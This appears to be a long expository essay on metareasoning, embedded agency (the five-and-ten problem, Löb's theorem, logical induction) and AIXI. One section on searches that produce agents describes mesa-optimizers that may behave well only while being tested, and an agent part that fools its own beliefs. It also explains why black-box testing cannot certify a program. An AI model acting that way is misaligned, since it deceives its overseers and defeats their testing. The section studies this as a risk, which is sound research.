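If the agent acts at once, it gets 0.5 on average whichever option it takes. If it computes first, half the time B turns out to be worth less than 0.5 and the agent takes A. The other half of the time B is worth between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and the agent takes B. The expected result is

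½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625

The computation improves the decision by 0.125, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that.

The gain comes only from cases where the agent changes its choice. If A were worth 0.9, B would beat it one time in ten, by an average of 0.05 when it did, so the same computation would be worth only 0.005.

Now suppose that the only drawback of computing is a delay that shrinks every reward by 10%. Computing first yields 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.5625, which is still more than the 0.5 from choosing immediately. If the delay shrinks rewards by 25%, computing first yields 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.47, and the agent should choose without computing. The break-even point is a loss of 20%.

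Whether an agent should compute before acting can depend on whether computing carries a fixed penalty or a delay that reduces the value of every option proportionally. If both options are worth 10 more, the computation still improves the decision by 0.125, so an agent facing a fixed penalty should decide exactly as before. But a delay that reduces value by 10% now loses more than 1, so the agent should act at once. Hay and colleagues use a fixed penalty. Horvitz's intensive-care example uses a proportional discount, which suits a patient whose prospects are all getting worse together.

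### When to stop

Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stops with probability one, because its expected number of computations is finite. Perfect knowledge of the options would raise the expected utility of the decision by a finite amount, and each computation reduces utility by c, so the expected number of computations cannot exceed that amount divided by c.

In the example above, perfect knowledge has a value of 0.125. Suppose the agent can learn about B only through simulations, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to B's true value and reduces the agent's utility by 0.01. The optimal policy runs at most 0.125/0.01 = 12.5 simulations on average. A separate theorem for problems of this form shows that it never runs more than 22.

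Some problems have no such cap. Suppose instead that B's probability of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, and the agent considers these equally likely. Then only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. If the penalty for each simulation is small enough, the optimal policy continues simulating while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Successes and failures could keep cancelling out, so the number of simulations has no fixed limit, although long runs are exponentially unlikely.

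Finding the optimal policy usually takes too much computation, so programs often use a one-step rule instead. Under this rule, a program treats the next computation as its last and runs it only if its result alone would justify the resources used. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would compute, the optimal policy would too, because stopping now cannot be optimal if doing one more computation and then acting is better.

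The converse fails, because a computation can be worthless alone and valuable with others. Horsch and Poole illustrate this in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* with the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose A is worth 0.6, while B is worth 1 if two hidden random bits differ and 0 if they match. Looking up one bit leaves the chance that they differ at one half, so the agent would still take A, and the one-step rule gives the lookup no value. Looking up both lets the agent take B if the bits differ and A if they match, for an average of 0.8. If each lookup subtracts 0.05, looking up both yields 0.7 on average, but an agent following the one-step rule stops immediately and gets 0.6.

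The same thing happens in less contrived problems whenever it takes several pieces of evidence to change one's mind. Callaway and colleagues imagine an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives and has time for only a few slow simulations. One simulation might not make her confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more might. Under a one-step rule, she would order the evacuation without running any.

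Better approximations look further ahead in a restricted way. The "blinkered" policy of Hay and colleagues considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. On test problems with 25 options, it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon found no single computation that could change its choice. They also tried a related rule, based on bounds on the value of further simulations, in the game of Go. The standard method for choosing simulations came from the theory of slot machines, where every trial is a bet, so it avoids moves that look bad. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. One program used their rule for the top-level choice and saved unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64% of its games against the standard version.

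### The regress

One objection to this theory is that choosing a computation is itself a computation. If the agent should weigh the resources that thinking uses, it should also weigh the resources that this weighing uses, and so on without end.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) uses the example of deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Your options include the sums you could save and the different ways you could deliberate before choosing one. You could also spend time choosing a way to deliberate, which adds more options. Each addition has the same justification as the one before, and it becomes unclear what problem you are facing or whether there is anything rational to do about it.

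The difficulty also appears in the mathematics. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues study agents such as a drone that must deal with gravity while it thinks, or a Mars rover planning as a sandstorm approaches. At each step the agent either follows its current plan or spends the step improving it. They prove that choosing optimally between the two, the metareasoning problem, is at most polynomially harder than the original planning problem. But the extra work is still too large to ignore, so the agent has to budget time for it, which is a further problem of the same kind. Setting up the metareasoning problem may even require running the planner to completion before the agent can decide whether planning is worthwhile.

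The engineers reply by making the top-level decision quick to compute. In Horvitz and Breese's model, finding the best stopping time means evaluating a short formula. They count this as a constant 0.01 seconds, against 9.16 seconds of problem-solving, so optimising it would gain little. In *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz likewise reports that an agent can benefit from spending some of its valuable reasoning time on how to solve the problem. This is a good reply where such a formula exists, but it gives no general reason to stop at that level. Horvitz acknowledged in 1987 that designers would have to limit metalevel effort by experiment or rule of thumb.

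Lipman's reply is more ambitious. Suppose you can choose between $100 and a prize that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. You know the rule but not what it implies, so Lipman treats the prize as uncertain from your point of view, although its value is already logically determined. Your options now include testing the number on a calculator. You may not know whether your calculator can do this, which is a new uncertainty, and you could resolve it by buying a book of algorithms, which is a new option.

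Lipman proves that this process reaches a fixed point, meaning a description whose options already include every way of resolving an uncertainty, and which already represents every uncertainty about those options. The construction generally has to continue past all the finite levels, into transfinite ones, because a procedure can use some computation from every finite level and so belong to none of them. It also needs a limit on how much one computation can reveal, since otherwise the description of the agent's uncertainty would always leave out some possible computations. At the fixed point, Lipman assumes that the agent picks the option it perceives as best, though its perceptions may be badly wrong.

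Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the person with the 500-digit number, goes through these levels to find a consistent description of that person's situation. His theorem therefore shows that a model of limited rationality need not contradict itself by assuming perfect rationality somewhere higher up. Thorstad accepts that the levels describe a person's problem and need not be in the person's head, but he still doubts the result. The effort of solving the problem rises rapidly with each level and the benefit soon shrinks, so the transfinite problem seems to have little to do with the one that real decision-makers face. His objection seems right as far as guidance is concerned, since someone planning for retirement can't use Lipman's theorem to decide when to stop planning.

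Another proposal is to stop at some level and accept whatever is good enough. Thorstad objects that acting without further thought is not guaranteed to turn out well enough, and that people must also decide what counts as good enough and in what order to consider the options.

### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, conclude that the earlier theories were judging the wrong thing. A standard for individual actions asks for the best move in chess, and a program that reliably finds it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A standard for individual deliberations, such as Type II rationality, asks for the best sequence of computations before each move, and finding that sequence can be harder than choosing the move. Designers do not control actions or deliberations directly. They control programs. An agent is "bounded optimal" if it runs the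 program

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**)

where l ranges over all programs that can run on the machine M, and V is the expected value of what happens when the program runs on that machine in the environments **E**. All the time the program spends, at whatever level, counts in V automatically, because the world keeps moving while the program runs.

By this standard, a chess program should have the highest expected tournament score of all the programs that fit in the given computer's memory. There are finitely many such programs, so at least one has the highest score, and by definition the computer can run it. Russell and Subramanian do not say which program that is.

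They do find the answer for much simpler agents, such as a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. In a small example, an agent has three routines, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it knows it has 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slowest routine and gets 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that program is worth only 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish in time. Running the 2-second routine and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25, and no other program does better. The designer works out this order in advance, so the agent doesn't need to reconsider its strategy for each letter.

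This removes the regress while the agent is running, but the designer still has to find the program. That search also uses computation, and it could go on too long or stop too soon. However, the designer can do it beforehand, and one search serves every decision the agent will ever make. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach for more complicated agents. They offer a weaker standard, under which a program is acceptable if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on hard enough problems. They also expect learning to play a large part in finding good designs.

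Judging programs also doesn't settle whether a single bad choice is rational. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may well be a good policy overall, because it saves so much effort. Thorstad argues that this doesn't make the wrong answer rational, and that we should assess the act, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate separately. Russell and Subramanian can agree, because their definition ranks programs without implying that everything the best program does is right.

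### Learning when to think

Callaway and colleagues let a program learn from practice how to choose its computations. The benefit of further computing normally lies between the gain from one more step and the gain from perfect information, both of which are fairly easy to calculate or estimate. Their method therefore scores each computation by a weighted average of the two, adds a term for perfect information about only the relevant part of the problem, and subtracts a weighted penalty for the computing used. It tunes the weights on practice problems.

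The bet on two hidden bits shows why this helps. One look by itself gains nothing and perfect information gains 0.2, so a rule that weights them equally gives the first look a value of 0.1. That is more than the look's cost of 0.05, so the agent takes it.

In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes was more likely and could first make up to 29 observations, with a penalty for each. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the optimal policy at every penalty tested. It beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36% wherever the optimal policy made more than one observation. An agent with a learned rule can decide what to compute without refuting the regress objection, because it applies the rule out of habit and never evaluates whether doing so is worthwhile. Training the rule took 500 rounds of adjustment with 2,500 practice problems in each, so the method makes sense only for decisions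 that recur. Callaway and colleagues think people learn to manage their thinking in a similar way. They note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov played nearly as well as the computer Deep Blue while evaluating about three positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

### What the theory still assumes

Metareasoning drops the assumption that thinking uses no time or other resources. It also partly drops the assumption that the agent is absent from its own model. The states of the metalevel problem are the agent's beliefs, and the agent plans for how they may change, but the model still leaves out the rule that picks the computations.

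The other two assumptions survive almost untouched. Callaway and colleagues state that computations "have no external effects", and Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, holds that they are valuable only through the actions they alter. Lin and colleagues go further than most by letting the world change during thought, but their formula shows how little this concedes. When the agent thinks, the probability of what happens next is the product of two terms:

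T(s, think, s′) × T_B(χ, χ′)

The first term gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′, and the second gives the probability that the planning program B moves from configuration χ to χ′. The first term does not depend on the program's contents, and the second does not depend on the state of the world, so the rover's thinking cannot change how the sandstorm approaches, and the sandstorm cannot impair the rover's thinking.

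A thinker in this theory changes only by learning. The formulas don't account for a computation that has started to go wrong, so under them a man who has had four drinks and is wondering whether he can drive would gain as much from another minute's thought as if he were sober.

A modeller can include some outside effects by penalising certain thoughts more heavily. If David takes offence at a blank look, the modeller can increase the penalty for each second of the woman's search. But a penalty applied to each thought as it occurs cannot represent the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which is made before the thinking begins.

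## Problems for a reasoner inside its own world

If an agent's model of the world includes how it decides, as Newcomb's problem seems to require, then its decision is also a fact in the model, and the agent may be able to work it out before deciding. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can lead an agent to get even a very easy choice wrong.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe two problems that an agent that knows its own program can face.

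In the first, the agent judges each act by what is likely to happen given that it performs the act. The probability of outcome B given act A is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

Suppose the agent has worked out that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then 0, and so is the probability that it takes the $5 and ends up five dollars richer. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't calculate what it would get by taking the $5, even though it knows everything about the two bills.

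In the second, the agent relies on proofs. Its program is as follows:

1. Spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

The universe is also a program, and it outputs whatever the agent outputs. Each program can refer to the other's code. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to find no reason to prefer the $5, leaving the agent to take the $10 by default.

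The reason is Löb's theorem, a result from 1955 about formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

Now let P be the sentence of the kind the agent searches for in which x is 5 and y is 0. According to P, the universe outputs 5 if the agent does, but outputs 0 if the agent outputs 10. The second half looks plainly false, but consider what follows if P has a proof:

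1. The agent finds the proof. Since x is greater than y, it outputs 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent does not output 10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.

So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this itself, because it has both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

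This is a proved result about these two programs. The agent believes nothing false, but it mistakenly treats "if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0" as information about what the $10 is worth, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought doesn't correct the error, and a shorter search would have left the agent better off. In the theory of metareasoning, by contrast, a computation may not be worth the resources it uses, but apart from using those resources it never makes the expected decision worse.

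Löb's theorem can also cause problems for reasoners with limited computing power. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He used it to show that programs able to write proofs about one another can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so this kind of circular reasoning can also help.

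Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a good general account of what "if I took the other one" means for an agent that is part of the world. They don't expect real machines to turn down $10 bills through such reasoning. People manage without such an account. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may be able to imagine taking the $5 only by supposing she has gone blind. The story is absurd, but she can still conclude from it that taking the $5 would be bad, so she chooses correctly.

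### Repairs and what they cost

The program above is slightly rigged, because 10 is its default. The agent could instead look for any proofs of what each action yields and then take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if we replace the universe with one that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly lengthen, so the agent may find a spurious one first. Garrabrant had informally conjectured that we could use proof length to identify the right answer to "what if?" questions. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which this method gives the wrong answer.

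Another repair stops the agent from predicting its own output. Under the "chicken rule", which a commenter describes in the LessWrong discussion *question issue with the 5 10 problem*, an agent that proves it will output 5 outputs 10 instead. This blocks the first step of the argument from Löb's theorem. Even if P is provable, the agent now outputs 5 only if it has not already found a proof that it will output 5. In the ideal case, where the agent searches all possible proofs, the formal system can't prove that no such proof exists. Proving that even one sentence is unprovable would prove the system consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

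Under the rule, an agent whose proofs are sound cannot prove what it is about to do, although an observer might. If its reasoning goes wrong, the rule can make it do the opposite of what it concluded, whatever is at stake.

A programmer could also leave the agent's code out of the facts that the proof search may use. The system then can't derive what the agent would do with a proof of P, so the argument can't start. A commenter in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this brings back a Cartesian barrier between the decision process and everything else.

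*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, a LessWrong post, proposes that the agent consider altered copies of itself. One copy takes the $5 and another takes the $10, both without deliberating, and the agent picks the action of whichever copy does best. This gives the right answer when only the choice affects the outcome. But if someone in the world reads the agent's code, they may treat a copy differently from the agent, because a copy that doesn't deliberate is a different program. The method also relies on the outside view that Demski and Garrabrant say an embedded agent lacks. To ask how another agent would do in its place, the agent must already have divided the world into itself and an environment where another agent could replace it.

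Another suggestion is that an agent can never be quite certain of its own behaviour, since its hardware might fail. The probability of taking the $5 is then above 0, so the division works, but the answer may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects that going right would mean it was insane, which would have bad consequences, so it goes left without learning anything about where the right-hand path leads.

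The agent could find out through epsilon-exploration, in which it occasionally picks an action at random, at moments it can't foresee. If it takes the $5 one time in a hundred, it loses five cents per choice on average and learns from experience what both bills are worth. This method works only if the choice recurs many times and the agent survives its mistakes, so a robot can't use it to learn that a falling anvil would destroy it.

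An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who judges character very well or can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so exploration makes stealing look profitable. But if the applicant had a regular policy of stealing, the interviewer would reject them.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a version of this with the two bills. A predictor that knows no more than the agent pays a bonus, say $100, if it expects the agent to take the $5. An agent that almost always takes the $5 then gets about $105 each time. When it explores and takes the $10, it gets $110, because the predictor still expected it to take the $5. The agent learns that the $10 is always worth $5 more and switches to it. The predictor then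 comes to expect this and stops paying the bonus, so the agent gets only $10 each time.

### Can you predict what you are deciding?

Some philosophers had already argued for something similar to the chicken rule. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that a model of someone's decision should contain no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Isaac Levi's slogan for this was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Spohn thinks you can say how likely you are to wear shorts outdoors next winter, but that such a prediction is out of place when you are deciding what to wear.

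One of his reasons is that these probabilities play no part in choosing. To choose, you need to know what each act would lead to and how much you would like that result. You then choose the act whose result you like best, however probable that act was.

His other reason concerns bets, the usual way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose you can buy a $10 ticket that pays $16 if you take the $5. You should buy it and take the $5, because the $6 gain brings your total to $11, which is better than the $10 you could take instead. A $5 ticket that pays $8 has the same odds but a gain of only $3, so you should decline it. Your willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain and doesn't measure how likely you thought you were to take the $5.

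Spohn's principle has a surprising consequence. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to walk to work or take the bus. She thinks she has a 90% chance of being late if she walks and 10% if she takes the bus. If she also puts her overall chance of being late at 30%, then the chance that she walks must be

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

So if she can't have a probability for walking, she can't have one for being late either, until she has decided.

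Levi (2007) argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that self-prediction would make theories of rational choice useless. Suppose you prefer a to b, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you choose a. Since you can buy the ticket and then choose a, you should be willing to pay up to $10 for it. If your betting odds measure your beliefs, you are certain that you will choose a. But then you can't regard b as a possible choice, so a rule that tells you to avoid b rules nothing out.

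Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't make you willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. Likewise, someone who doubts that she will choose *a* shouldn't pay $10 for the ticket. Levi answers that a person who controls both the bet and the act has no room for such doubt, and that if she doesn't control the act, she isn't deliberating about it.

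Levi seems to have the better of this exchange, but it resolves less than it might appear to. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can have ordinary betting odds on an act they are now choosing, but concludes that a person can have a degree of belief without matching betting odds. Levi concedes that probabilities for one's own acts are not incoherent, only useless. Rabinowicz suggests that they can save time, since you can give little thought to an option you are very unlikely to choose. He also suggests that changing self-predictions can explain why some decisions won't settle. If a man believes that Death has foreseen which city he will flee to, then the more he expects to choose one city, the better the other looks.

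Joyce goes further in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) and holds that agents need beliefs about their own acts to understand themselves as free. For example, as a woman comes to see that the bus is better, she becomes more confident that she will decide to take it. Her belief is justified because it helps to make itself true, even though she has learned nothing new about herself. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, so he leaves out the probability of an act when calculating how good it is.

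Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, and his opponents don't. Both sides accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, which means that while deliberating, you may ignore evidence about what you are likely to do.

The five-and-ten program violates this principle. It leaves the $10 because of a sentence that is true only because it leaves the $10. It resembles Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he will never write a review he has good reason to write. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to such unhappy cases. She starts from people who correctly predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do, like the woman who knows she will take the $10. Self-prediction need not be harmful, then,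 but a programmer faces the difficulty of identifying which of an agent's conclusions depend on a fact about its own choice, so that the agent can ignore them.

The philosophers also have an answer to the division by zero. Rabinowicz suggests that a person can have a probability for an outcome given an act without having one for the act itself, and Liu and Price find the same idea in Frank Ramsey's work from the 1920s. If these conditional probabilities are basic, nobody has to divide by P(A). But the laws of probability then barely constrain what an agent expects from acts it is certain not to perform, so an agent certain not to take the $10 bill could consistently believe that the bill would explode if it took it.

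### New beliefs without new observations

These difficulties are worst for an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Standard probability theory assumes such an agent, since it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If such an agent knows its own code, it also knows what it will do.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to describe a reasoner without this ability. They contrast two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. The output may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, which you can't work out by thinking. Or it may depend on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you can work out without observing anything new.

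Ordinary probability theory can't represent the second kind of uncertainty. If the digit is even, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, because anything implies a logical truth. A statement can't be more probable than what it implies. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit.

It follows from Gödel's work that no computable assignment of probabilities can fit all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A reasoner that starts with computable guesses about mathematics is therefore wrong somewhere from the start, and Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs can swing back and forth forever as it learns more theorems and updates.

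Logical induction instead treats the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 50% on some day, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps producing theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

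Suppose the market keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, for digits too remote to calculate in time. About one in ten of them is a 7. A trader who sells a share of each receives 50 cents and pays out 10 cents on average, so she makes 40 cents a share for as long as this continues. Traders can't keep profiting like this from a logical inductor, so it must learn to price the shares at about 10 cents, a sensible estimate for digits that nobody has computed.

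Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. They also prove that any logical inductor becomes consistent in the limit, often recognises patterns long before it can check the individual cases, and learns what its own current beliefs are without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, as a person might if they expected to have thought for longer by then.

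This is the clearest mathematical model of a thinker that changes by thinking alone. It is highly impractical, because the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with poor bounds on how long that takes. It also does not choose what to think about, so it cannot do metareasoning.

Logical uncertainty only partly solves the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is still unsure what its program will do can assign a probability to taking each bill. But with more thought it may become nearly certain which bill it will take, and then it has little basis for its beliefs about taking the other. Garrabrant's agent with the $100 bonus, which is built on a logical inductor, has to explore for this reason, and exploring loses it the bonus.

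### Changing oneself and building successors

A logical inductor's thoughts change only its beliefs, but someone who can reason about her own reasoning may also want to change how she will decide. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

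Alice sees that her card is low. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about her, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1. On average she loses 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents. Before the deal, Alice would therefore like to commit to never showing her card.

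Under updateless decision theory, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. The theory handles this game well, but the earlier self has to foresee every situation and choose a response to each. With two actions and ten possible observations, it already has to compare 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and it knows less than the later self who will act.

An embedded agent can bind itself by rewriting its own code, or it can build a successor to act for it. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two, because to an embedded agent its future self is just another part of the environment. Either way, the aim is usually to produce a more capable reasoner, whose actions the agent can't predict exactly. Similarly, a driver visiting a new city plans her route but not each step, and trusts herself to work out the rest when she gets there.

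Löb's theorem makes this kind of trust hard to formalise. Suppose an agent and its successor use the same formal system, and the agent will hand over only if it can prove that whatever the successor proves is true. The agent then needs to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, a system that can do this can prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent that trusts its successor without such a proof can remain consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it always expects its later self to do it. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant knew of successful designs only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

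The obstacle itself is proved, but most of the rest of what they write about successors is what they call an informal survey, based on examples and open questions. They argue that nobody yet has a theory that would tell a self-improving agent how to be sure of keeping its goals, though they don't prove that such an agent will lose sight of them.

### Searches that produce agents

An agent may also create another agent without meaning to. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a system for building houses that hands the stairs to a sub-process. If the sub-process's only goal is good stairs, it may propose excellent stairs that ruin the house. A designer aware of this risk can try to give the sub-process a goal that refers back to the house. That is harder when the system doesn't know how to divide up a problem and has to search a huge range of programs for one that works. The program it finds may itself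 be searching for ways to achieve some goal, in which case Demski and Garrabrant call it a mesa-optimizer. The search selected this program because it did well on the goal being tested, but its own goal may be different. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well only until the tests are over.

In the metareasoning models, a computation ends and leaves behind a better estimate, but in a reasoner inside its own world it can leave behind a program that keeps running and works against the process that started it. Demski and Garrabrant sketch an agent, which they admit is a caricature, with one part that forms beliefs and another that pursues goals and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes too capable, it may find it easier to fool the first part than to achieve its goals. This failure happens inside the agent, before it takes any outward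 action.

They do give a mathematical reason why testing may not be enough. Suppose a search returns a program that nobody can read, and we need it to print only 1s. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be sure of a program just by watching it, we would have to wait until every program of the same length that ever prints a 0 would have printed its first one. That time grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so we have no general way to calculate when it is safe to stop watching.

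This result concerns the worst case, for a tester who can't look inside the program, so it doesn't establish how often a search will find a program with aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant cite evolution as evidence that this can happen, since it selected organisms for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. But that is a single example, and evolution ran for billions of years with no designer checking the results.

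### Actors that last for a moment

The researcher Oliver Sourbut has suggested a way of looking at all these changes together. Sourbut treats the momentary actor as more basic than the lasting agent we normally think of, which observes and acts many times. Each momentary actor takes a single action and then becomes part of the world's history. Its action may or may not bring about later actors that resemble it.

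On this view, updating a memory is a mild form of self-modification, and self-modification is one way of building a successor. A thought action fits this view because one momentary actor performs it and it shapes the next. Sourbut thinks the ordinary picture works well for people and animals because natural selection favoured creatures that stay coherent over time. Artificial agents may have less reason to stay coherent, since they may find other ways to influence later actors.

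He offers this as an aid to intuition and leaves open what counts as an act and how long a moment lasts. It doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, and in one respect makes it starker, because an actor with only one action can't try both bills and compare them. Anything it knows from experience about the bill it leaves behind must come from earlier actors that took that bill.

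## What has been proved about AIXI and its embedded variants

AIXI avoids the five-and-ten problem, which arises when an agent appears in its own model, because AIXI's model doesn't include AIXI. A single formula defines AIXI completely, so theorists can change one part of the formula to make the agent part of its environment, and then prove the consequences.

### The formula

At step k, AIXI chooses its action by this rule, which Demski and Garrabrant use as their model of how Alexei thinks:

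aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step AIXI plans for. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each program has the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so every extra bit halves the weight.
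- U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that turn AIXI's actions into exactly the observations and rewards in question. These include everything AIXI has already seen, so a program that got the past wrong drops out.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until step m.
- The alternating sums and maxima make up a plan. At each later step, AIXI averages over what it might observe and assumes that it will then take the best action.

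Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one step to go, AIXI presses left, because its expected reward is 1, while the right button's is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

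With two steps to go, AIXI tries the right button first. If the reward is 4, it presses right again and ends with 8. If the reward is 0, it presses left and ends with 1. The average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, which is better than the 2 it would get from pressing left twice. AIXI therefore explores when there is time to use what it learns, and needs no separate rule for exploration.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same averaging into a measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No agent can score higher than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as this upper bound, but warns that neither AIXI nor the score is computable. Demski and Garrabrant regard the optimality result as fairly trivial, since AIXI is defined as the agent that does best on this average.

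### An agent outside its world

AIXI is dualistic because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy. The formula builds this in in two ways. First, the actions a₁…aₘ are inputs to the environment program, so hypotheses don't need to account for where they come from. Second, the maximum at each later step is calculated on the assumption that AIXI will still be maximising then. If AIXI were the man deciding whether to drive to the party, it would take the car, because its plan assumes perfect judgement at midnight. For the same reason, it fails to foresee what the anvil would do to it.

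AIXI is also not one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and it is not. To weigh the programs, AIXI has to know what each of them outputs, and no program can work this out for all programs, because some run forever without producing anything. A computer that ran forever could approach AIXI's beliefs from below. AIXI's exact choices are harder to compute. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google point out that no program's guesses are guaranteed to settle on those choices, even eventually.

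### Realizability

Many guarantees about learning require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability, but one useful guarantee holds without it. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the agent will always give the actual course of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that this hypothesis gave it. AIXI therefore predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world.

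Other guarantees can fail without realizability. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either a quarter or three-quarters of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of three-quarters, and each tail divides them by three. The difference between the number of heads and tails fluctuates without limit in both directions, so the agent forever switches between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant list this among several such failures, including bad estimates of averages and mistakes about causes. They add that all existing results about how well AIXI acts, rather than how well it predicts, assume realizability.

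The condition is hard to meet when the world contains other agents like AIXI. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player predicts the other by running the other's program, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

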